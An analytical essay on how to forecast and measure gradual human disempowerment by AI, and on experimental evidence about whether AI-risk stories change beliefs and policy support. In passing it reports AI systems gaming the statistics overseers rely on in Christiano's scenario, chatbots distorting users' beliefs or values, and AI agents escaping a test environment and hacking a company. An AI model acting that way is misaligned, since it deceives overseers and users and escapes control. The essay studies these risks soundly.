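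But the conditions don't mention AI. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 would have satisfied three of them. Share prices more than halved, house prices in Phoenix collapsed, and by mid-2009 consumer prices were lower than a year before. If a similar crisis occurred, Citrini's scenario would count as having happened even if no company had replaced any workers with AI.

The contract could also resolve to "no" while people were losing their influence. In a country whose government is funded by AI profits, share and house prices might rise for years, and early retirement might keep unemployment low. Only the condition about labour's share would be met, and the contract needs more than one to resolve to "yes".

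Solflare has listed the chance of a "yes" at 27 per cent and, at another time, 31 per cent. Both figures look high for an event on the scale of a severe financial crisis. At 31 per cent, someone who thought the true chance was 10 per cent could have bought "no" for 69 cents and expected to get back 90 cents on average, a return of 30 per cent by July 2028, before fees. Either many traders thought the danger was real, or few people with money were following the market. Either way, the price is an estimate of how likely these economic conditions are, whatever causes them.

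### No event, no date, no agreed measure

Despite these faults, the Citrini contract will be settled by July 2028. Most gradual stories have no such deadline. Critch's and Christiano's give no dates, so their defenders can always reply that the process hasn't gone far enough yet.

Gradual scenarios also lack a decisive event that would show whether they had come true. Suppose that in 2045 people still vote, most of them live on a state dividend, and governments nearly always follow the advice of AI systems. One observer says that people have lost control, while another says they have good advisers and could ignore them at any time. The observers agree on the facts but disagree about what would happen if people tried to change course, and nobody can observe that until somebody tries.

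A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raised the same problem about alignment. Researchers can grade a benchmark score, but they can't confirm that a model is aligned, and they may not learn that it isn't until something goes badly wrong. Likewise, a society might not discover that it can't take back control until it needs to.

Christiano's story is also hard to score because its AI systems learn to improve the statistics that officials rely on, whether or not the underlying situation improves. If he is right, crime figures and surveys of public satisfaction will look best when they are least reliable. Testing his story therefore requires some evidence that those systems can't influence, such as interviews by people who don't report to the agency whose figures are being checked.

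### Clusters of questions

In Foreign Affairs in 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners write several scenarios, then look for short-term questions whose answers would suggest which scenario is approaching. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers and can revise them as news arrives. Together, the answers can shift people's estimates years before the outcome is known, though no single answer is decisive.

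Here is an invented cluster of questions for the story of the state that lives on AI profits, each with a deadline of the end of 2032.

| Question | What a "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Will corporate income tax supply more than a fifth of American federal revenue in any year? | The state depends less on people's earnings |
| Will labour's share of gross domestic income fall below 50 per cent in any quarter, on first release? | Workers have less economic weight |
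| Will any G7 country let a tax or benefits agency reject appeals without a human official? | People are losing a way to correct the system |
| Will any G7 country let police machines use force without an officer's approval? | The state needs fewer people to obey its orders |
| Will any G7 parliament make an agency bring back human staff for work it had automated? | Voters can still reverse the process |

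A "yes" to the last question should lower confidence in the story. The question is included because a cluster of only bad signs would repeat the fault that Jedlička found in the stories.

Suppose a forecaster gives this future a 10 per cent chance. She thinks each of the first three questions has a 60 per cent chance of a "yes" if the country is heading there and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. One "yes" raises her estimate to 18 per cent, three raise it to 47 per cent, and three "no" answers lower it to 2 per cent. But the figures for three answers are right only if each answer is a separate piece of evidence. A boom in AI profits would push up corporate tax and push down labour's share, so she would be counting the same news twice. If one cause explained all three "yes" answers, her estimate should stay near 18 per cent.

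Choosing good questions is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent tournament records, gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

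They expected one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one. Several questions together might do better, but the result suggests that people can watch the same events for years and still disagree about where they lead. Gradual disempowerment is less clearly defined than extinction, so people will probably find it harder to agree about.

The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and a slow process is more plausible over a longer period. But these figures aren't estimates of gradual disempowerment, because they cover extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being, and wouldn't count a future in which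 people were numerous, content and powerless.

### What to measure

The most obvious indicator in the official statistics is labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers in pay and benefits. In the United States it was falling long before chatbots existed, for reasons economists still dispute, so a further fall wouldn't show that AI was responsible. It also doesn't measure how pay is divided among workers. An AI engineer who earns millions counts as a worker, so labour's share could hold steady while a few thousand people took over income that used to go to many more.

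Tax sources are closer to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because they show what a government depends on. Corporate income tax supplies about a tenth of American federal revenue, while personal income tax and payroll taxes supply most of the rest. By this measure, the United States is far from depending on AI profits. But the figures could miss the early stages, because AI companies' employees and shareholders pay personal income tax on what they earn from their shares, which makes the state look as if it still depends on ordinary earnings. The corporate share could also rise because a parliament raised the tax rate, without any change in who does the work.

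Neither indicator measures people's judgement. The study *Who's in Charge?*, led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs that users were losing their judgement in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. These were cases in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's values with its own or prompting actions that the user wouldn't endorse. Some users, for example, had Claude write entire personal messages about delicate matters and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the overall rate rose over time.

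Users also gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This supports the gradual stories on one point, because people who like what is happening to them won't complain about it. We can't conclude much from this about society as a whole, because the researchers saw conversations with one company's product and usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. The rise could also have come from a change in who was using the chatbot or what they used it for.

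For institutions, the most informative measures would compare what people decide with an AI system's advice to what they would have decided without it. In the invented tax office, officers who overturn only 1 per cent of decisions may be deferring to the system, or the system may be right 99 per cent of the time. The planners' test, in which staff assess some returns without seeing the system's decision, would distinguish between these explanations. If staff reached a different result in 10 per cent of cases but overturned only 1 per cent on appeal, most of their disagreement would be disappearing once they saw its decision. The system might still be right more often than they were, but the hearing would no longer be much of a check on it.

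That test shows whether officials still use their own judgement, but not whether they could manage without the system. To find out, the office could switch the system off for a week each year and record how many returns the staff get through and how many mistakes they make. If they handled half the usual number in the first year and a tenth in the fifth, the office would have a dated record of staff losing the ability to work without the system, a kind of loss that Forster's characters never noticed.

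## Do stories about AI change what people believe and which policies they support?

An experiment could show within an hour whether a story of gradual disempowerment changes its readers' minds, although it may take decades to learn whether the story was accurate. We know of no such experiment on a full story of gradual disempowerment, on *AI 2027* or on a film about AI. Researchers have mostly tested shorter material, such as brief stories, headlines, articles and single arguments.

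A story may change one kind of opinion without changing others. A man who reads about a laid-off accountant might become much more worried about AI, but still put the chance that people will lose control of their societies at 5 per cent and still oppose a tax on AI companies. So to say that a story "works", we have to know whether it changed readers' concern, their probability estimates or their support for a policy.

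### One victim or many

In the most direct test of stories about AI, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about one of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. For each risk, one version of the text was about a single victim and another used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

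Concern rose after every text, but more after those about a single victim. This fits the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to feel more for one person in need than for many. Participants also found the victim stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this vividness explained the larger rise in concern.

Both groups read about the same risks, so this was a fair test of the effect of adding an individual victim. It is a weaker test of how much any of the texts raised concern, because nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and people may change their answer just because someone asks them twice. The difference between the versions could also be small, because if about 900 people read each version, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant.

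The most persuasive story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was invented and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. A story evidently doesn't have to be true to raise concern, though this may not hold for subjects less frightening than nerve agents.

Gradual disempowerment often has no obvious victim. In the invented tax office, for example, Ana is pleased with the settlement her AI negotiates. Stories about unemployment can have one, such as the product manager in Citrini's memo who ends up driving for Uber, so a writer looking for a victim will tend to choose that subject. Readers may then finish the story more worried about jobs than about who is in control.

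### Putting the reader in the story

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made each participant the main character of a story. Their AI system asked participants about their lives and wrote an opening in which a policy failure affected them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested the next few words. They accepted about one suggestion in six.

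The two experiments were about cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI. In each, about a third of the participants wrote about their own lives, a third read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured how close the issue felt to people's lives and what they thought of policies on it. The table gives the advantage of the people who wrote about themselves, in standard deviations.

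| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 means the average person who wrote about how a satellite attack would affect their own life supported action more strongly than about 71 per cent of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, the figure is only 56 per cent.

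We can also roughly estimate the effect of the experts' stories alone. On closeness to science funding, the writers scored 0.80 SD higher than the people who wrote about something unrelated and 0.36 higher than the readers, so the readers scored about 0.44 higher than the unrelated group. The same subtraction gives 0.52 for satellites. But on policy attitudes, the readers scored 0.06 lower than the unrelated group for science funding and 0.13 higher for satellites, and groups of about 300 people could differ by that much by chance. Because *AI 2027* and Citrini's memo are also fixed texts written by somebody else, the readers' results are probably the better guide to their effects. They might make a danger feel much closer while hardly changing what readers want done about it.

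Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes moved less on science funding than on satellite security because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing changed policy attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with reading the expert's story. Among the rest, it changed them hardly at all. Opinions on AI may still be less settled, as with satellite security. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI hasn't yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, so fewer people will have taken their opinion on it from their party.

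Many participants said the satellite story made them notice how much they relied on satellites, for example whenever they paid by card. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a dependence that people rarely notice, that of the state and the economy on ordinary people. A similar exercise might ask participants to imagine going on strike in 2045 and finding that work carries on without them.

The complaints are just as relevant to people who write scenarios. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became absorbed in their own problem and forgot about the policy. In the science study, about 13 per cent of the substantive complaints were of this kind. A reader of Ana's story could likewise get angry about her tax bill without wondering who decides what bakers owe.

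These experiments also compare people who write their own scenario with people who read a finished one, which the older research on judgement did not do. Writing had more effect, but nobody checked whether it made people's beliefs more accurate. Participants answered the questions straight after the task, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

### Science fiction and a vivid scenario

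In a survey experiment on "killer robots" published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more frightening films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people choose which films to watch, so an existing dislike of armed robots may have influenced which ones they had seen.

The nearest thing to a randomised test of an AI scenario is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, each of whom read one of four passages. These were an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; a sober explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology; and, for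 comparison, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Participants' concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. They responded to the dramatic scenario much as they did to the magazine article, and found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

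Scenarios could still affect experts despite this result, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing only final answers would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, twice the effect of the experts' stories on closeness in the science-funding experiment. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes the test more sensitive, but it would still miss a small effect.

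### Does a warning make people more worried?

A story is worth the extra work only if it does better than a plain warning, so tests of plain warnings are a useful comparison. The largest of these tests used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

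The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which is proportionally about half as large, and it was no longer clearly more than chance after a correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. Without that correction, about three of the hypotheses would have seemed true by luck at the usual threshold even if all were false.

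The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. There was no consistent sign that it does, and participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen. A story of gradual disempowerment includes both, since it begins with job losses and unreliable information and ends with a permanent loss of control. The result suggests that describing the loss of control needn't make readers care less about the earlier harms, but the experiments didn't test a text that combines them.

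Longer warnings can have a larger effect. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or nothing. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect.

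In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles on the dangers of AI. Most of the study was about something else, and the packet was included to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

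The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change in people's answers than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive for questions about humans losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change for questions about AI replacing human workers. So people came away with a worse opinion of AI in general, but not clearly more convinced of the two ideas that matter most to stories of gradual disempowerment.

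The study compared only the same people's answers before and after reading. On safety testing and loss of control, the two surveys also asked different questions, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions invited more doubt, answers would have shifted without any reading. The question about AI's effect on society avoids this problem, and it produced the strongest result.

### Do the probabilities move?

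People who become more worried about AI don't necessarily change their estimates of the risk much. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. Their average estimate was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent, and a typical argument raised the average by only about 1.3 percentage points. About 65 per cent kept the same estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it.

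In an earlier round, which presented the same arguments with counterarguments underneath, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Most scenarios don't come with a list of objections, but a reader who also sees a critical review might end up less convinced than before reading either.

One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll was a fake. It was presented as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked lower at raising their estimates of the risk, but still above two of the genuine arguments. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and informal, but the result suggests that people may call an argument compelling without having weighed it.

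Arguments about ordinary human activities getting out of hand raised people's estimates the most, ahead of those about hostile new kinds of agent. That seems promising for gradual stories, most of which don't need a machine with ambitions. However, an argument about interactions among many AI systems, which is closer to Critch's production web, was among the least effective. Only about 45 people saw each argument in the main poll, so a repeat could easily produce a different ranking.

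Estimates rose much more at a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI, summarised the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys.

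The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so the median can jump by 20 points if the middle person moves up one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times. Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

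The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The event may well have changed minds, but the survey can't show that it would do the same with an ordinary audience.

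People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kuhn and Sniezek's students had also become more confident after reading scenarios, whether or not the scenarios agreed, so increased confidence isn't good evidence that someone has learned something.

### What do people want done?

The frightening article in the Oxford experiment raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things at once. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the hopeful article's result.

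The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found much smaller changes in opinion. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 American adults into groups and told them that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date. People who read a forecast became slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses stayed about the same, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

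The most distant forecast, for 2060, worried people most and was the only one that significantly raised concern about job loss, perhaps because readers found it more believable than a warning about 2026. If so, writers who choose an early date to create urgency may convince fewer readers, and the slow pace of most gradual stories could be an advantage. But this was one experiment with short forecasts, and the 2060 result may not replicate.

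The two experiments may disagree because the Oxford articles were about catastrophes that a regulator might prevent, while the forecasts were about job losses that retraining or income support would only soften. People may also need to see how a policy would help. Some participants who wrote about satellites complained that their stories didn't explain how better security could have prevented the attack. If so, Plan A, which is mostly about what governments do, should change policy views more than the bleak ending of *AI 2027*, though nobody seems to have tested this.

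Campaigners have also tested which messages people prefer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. One of the few written like a story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored low enough to lower the average for its theme.

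This is evidence about what holds people's attention more than about what persuades them. Somebody who finds a message about children the most compelling may already have agreed with it. The method also ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if all of them are effective. Two of the four researchers also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Still, the ranking suggests that a story of gradual disempowerment would hold more readers if it began with somebody's job, as most such stories do.

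In the summer of 2026, the polling firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, stories that make people more worried may add little to their existing support for such policies.

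In the first round, Engagious gave the warnings of AI company heads as the reason to worry, which didn't convince conservatives. In the second round, it described a real event from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", but it also replaced other parts of the script between rounds, and it reports no sample size or comparison group.

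The true story worked best for the pollsters, while a made-up story was the most persuasive in the experiment with the victims. Both results can be right because the victim experiment measured concern, while the pollsters were trying to make catastrophe seem plausible. An invented scene may be enough to frighten people who still want to see a real case before they believe catastrophe could happen. That would make it harder to persuade people that gradual disempowerment is plausible, because it may never produce a single event as dramatic as the hacking of Hugging Face.

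### The missing experiment

Full-length works about AI already have large audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 5.8 million views for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from superhuman AI, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* is less effective than it could be because people underestimate exponential growth and so find its pace unrealistic, but they haven't tested this.

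*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, comes fairly close to testing whether stories about AI change beliefs and policy support, though its videos are explanations rather than stories. Each of a planned 1,500 participants would watch a video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated piece of economic theory. They would then answer questions on jobs, redistribution and AI regulation. The registry entry has no results yet.

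A proper test of a gradual story's effect on readers would need at least four groups. The first would read a story such as Laine's "A History of the Future", perhaps shortened to take twenty minutes. The second would read a plain account of the same events and arguments, of the same length but without characters or scenes. The third would read an equally long story about something else. The fourth would read an equally vivid story whose mechanism makes no sense, such as one where people lose control of the state because AI writes most of the songs.

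If the gradual story raised concern by 0.40 standard deviations compared with the unrelated story, but by only 0.10 compared with the plain account, most of the effect would come from the facts and arguments. A writer could then drop the characters and keep most of it. If the story about songs also raised concern by 0.35, readers would be responding mainly to the style. No existing experiment can separate these possibilities for a full story about AI.

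Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or more than 6,000 altogether, to detect a difference of 0.10 SD four times out of five. They should also use several gradual stories, since a result from one might depend on its plot. And they would have to analyze everyone assigned to a text, including people who stopped reading. If half the readers of a long scenario stop after ten pages, those who finish will mostly be people who were already interested, and comparing only them with the other groups would make the story look more persuasive than it is.

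Afterwards, the researchers should ask about concern, probability and policy separately, and ask again a month later. Each policy should come with a drawback, such as slower tax refunds in return for a human official who hears appeals, because nearly everyone will support a safeguard that has none. The researchers could ask some participants for the chance that people lose control of their government by 2060, and others for the chance that this happens because the state comes to depend on AI profits for revenue. The second can't be more likely than the first. If the second got a higher average estimate only among people who had read the story, the story would have distorted their judgement, even if it had also taught them a lot about taxes.

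## How large and lasting are the effects of dramatised risks in other fields?

Nobody has run that experiment on a full story about AI, but researchers have tested stories about health, prejudice, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades. On average, a story moves its audience about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its message. Its advantage over a plain account of the same subject is small or uncertain, and the effect of a single story tends to shrink over the following weeks.

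### Absorption and argument

The best-known explanation of how stories persuade is narrative transportation, or being absorbed in a story. Suppose a leaflet tells a mother to have her daughter vaccinated. She knows somebody wants to change her mind, so she may look for reasons to disagree. If she watches a drama about a family that put off the vaccine, she wants to know what happens to the girl, and stopping to argue would spoil the story. Absorbed people also react more emotionally and experience the events as real, according to *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos*. They may start to see things from a character's point of view, which researchers call identification.

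There is only weak evidence for the plausible idea that stories persuade people by absorbing them. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined experiments that compared a story with a message in another form, such as a brochure. In the seven experiments that measured absorption, stories absorbed people more, but more absorbed people were only slightly more persuaded. In the statistical model, absorption accounted for 0.01 of the stories' persuasive advantage and everything else for 0.13. When people answered again later, the part due to absorption could have been chance.

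If stories persuade by making readers less likely to argue back, they should work less well when their purpose is obvious. *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients’ and Mothers’ Narratives in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, a Japanese trial, lists obvious persuasive intent as a weakness of its own material. Citrini's memo has the same weakness, because its preface tells readers which danger to prepare for.

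A story may also need a decent argument to persuade people. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein found that watching conspiracy-themed television didn't make people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. One explanation they offer is that the characters' arguments were too weak to convince anybody.

### The average effect

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with more than 24,000 participants. It pools the experiments' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Audiences ended up 0.24 standard deviations closer to the story's message than people who saw or heard nothing, or something unrelated.

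| What the experiments measured | Effect of the story (SD) |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 |
| Intentions | 0.30 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 |
| How important people think the issue is | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| What people think others do or approve of | 0.06 (could be chance) |

An earlier meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) found larger effects. Its correlations convert to about 0.35 SD for beliefs and intentions and 0.39 SD for attitudes.

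In the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, the average effect was much larger in laboratories (0.32 SD) than in the field (0.11 SD), and the field figure could be due to chance. A student in a laboratory has to sit through the whole film, while someone listening to a radio drama at home may be cooking dinner. The laboratory figure therefore probably overstates how much a story affects people who come across it in ordinary life.

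Many people who write warnings mainly want the public to take a danger more seriously, so the figure for importance matters most to them. Only four of the studies measured it, and their results ranged from 0.04 to 0.69. These experiments also didn't test written stories, the form most AI scenarios take.

Only 14 of the 77 experiments compared a story with a plain message of equivalent content. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but the data were too limited to conclude much. For attitudes, plausible effects ranged from a large disadvantage for stories to a very large advantage.

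Oschatz and Marker got a more precise answer from 14 studies, nearly all about health. Stories were more persuasive than non-narrative messages by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards. The difference was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs. On this evidence, a story about a state funded by AI profits might win more support for protecting citizens than an essay would, but wouldn't do more to convince readers that such a state is coming.

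Several other experiments found no advantage for stories. In one, undergraduates read either fiction or non-fiction about climate change, and beliefs and intentions changed by about the same amount in both groups. *You don't have to tell a story!* did not confirm its main prediction, that corrections of false information work better as stories. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of such research, points out that many of the studies that found no advantage used short fact-checks and testimonials, which give readers little time to become absorbed. That objection is reasonable, and it would apply less to a text as long as *AI 2027*.

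A story could still be worth writing even if it were no more persuasive than a report, because more people might read it. If a report moves 10,000 readers by 0.25 SD and a film moves five million viewers by 0.20 SD, the film has a far larger total effect. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that they attract a larger audience, but their data couldn't test this.

### What people remember

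Stories might also persuade by being easier to remember. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told 985 people about invented products and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. With no other information, the right answer was 50 per cent. For one product, participants then got a statistic, such as that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a single review with the story behind it, such as one in which Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter and vows never to return to the restaurant. Everyone gave an estimate straight away and another the next day.

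| | Change in the estimate straight away | Change still present a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points |

The statistic had slightly more influence at first, but lost 73 per cent of it in a day, while the story lost about a third. By then 61 per cent of people could correctly remember having read a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27 per cent for a statistic.

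Stories seem to last in memory more because they are unlike everything else there than because they are vivid and stir people's feelings. Vividness and feeling may play a part, but people remembered stories with mixed or neutral details nearly as well. When Graeber and colleagues made the stories resemble one another, their influence faded faster. When they asked people who had been given a statistic to also imagine a typical review, the statistic's influence lasted longer. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they add that people remember a story better when its content resembles whatever prompts them to think of it.

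This is awkward for stories of gradual disempowerment. Many of them have the same plot, so someone who reads several may soon confuse them. News of layoffs might remind a reader of Citrini's memo, but it is hard to think of a headline that would remind anyone of a story in which the treasury stops depending on wages. Odd, specific details can make a story easier to tell apart from the others. A plain report can include memorable examples too. In a summary republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann recommend adding representative anecdotes to statistics.

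### After weeks and months

The evidence on effects beyond a day is harder to interpret. In the experiments that Oschatz and Marker combined, researchers questioned people again between one day and six months later, after about two months on average. Stories still had a larger effect than other messages, by 0.16 SD. Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists.

However, a story can keep a constant lead over a leaflet while its own effect fades. Suppose the story initially moves people by 0.40 SD and the leaflet by 0.26. If the figures two months later are 0.25 and 0.11, the story still leads by 0.14 but has lost more than a third of its effect.

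The lead may also shrink over time. Oschatz and Marker estimated that it fell by 0.002 SD for each extra day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it comes to 0.12 SD, which is most of the lead. The estimate is rough because it compares different experiments with different delays. It doesn't prove that the advantage disappears, but it makes their conclusion less secure than it sounds. The delayed lead was also smaller for fiction, at 0.08 SD, and could have been due to chance.

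Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 SD in measurements taken immediately and 0.20 SD in those taken at least a day later. The apparent decline is modest, but the comparison has a similar problem because these are mostly different experiments, and researchers who plan to come back after a year may choose longer or better dramas. Almost all the experiments that measured the same story's effect both early and late found a decline.

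Longer works may have more durable effects. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* followed readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's non-fiction book about where food comes from. Only some of their new attitudes remained a year later.

### Climate fiction

Climate change is probably the closest parallel to gradual disempowerment, because it is slow, has many causes, and everyone contributes to it without meaning to. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on fiction about it. The participants were Americans who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. Some read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future of drought. Others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story about people who avoid thinking about climate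 change. A control group read an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace.

Readers of both climate stories became more worried about climate change and considered it more important. They were also more likely to think that it would harm them personally and cause more disasters and poverty. Schneider-Mayerson, in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, calls the effects small to medium. When the team questioned the same people again a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant, though some effect too small to detect may have remained.

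Empirical Ecocriticism, a site for research on how environmental stories affect audiences, concludes that the effect of any one message fades and that people need to hear it repeatedly from different sources. It also predicts that novels will have stronger and longer-lasting effects than short stories. Both ideas are sensible, but this experiment didn't test either of them.

The two climate stories had similar effects, which is the most encouraging result for writers of gradual stories. Simpson's story shows people in the present failing to face a slow catastrophe, but not the catastrophe itself. If that result holds up, a story about Ana's tax bill could worry people without ending in riots.

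But the experimenters decided who read what, and outside an experiment people choose for themselves. For *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 readers of climate novels. They tended to be younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than people who didn't read such books. A novel whose back cover gives its subject will mostly reach people who already agree with it. Schneider-Mayerson therefore suggests that writers who want to reach others shouldn't market their books as climate fiction. Citrini's memo did something similar for AI, because it looked like investment research and reached people who would never open a book about the end of human control.

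### Two disaster films

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. Many people expected it to transform public opinion, and some feared it would. Surveys from before and after the broadcast found that viewers thought about nuclear war more, but the defence policies Americans supported changed little overall. One likely reason is that almost everyone already believed nuclear war would be terrible. People disagreed about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent it, and a film showing the effects of an attack couldn't resolve that disagreement.

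The effect of such a widely discussed film is also hard to measure. The network promoted it for weeks and broadcast a debate straight afterwards, so people who missed the film still heard a lot about it. If what they heard changed their minds too, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the film's influence.

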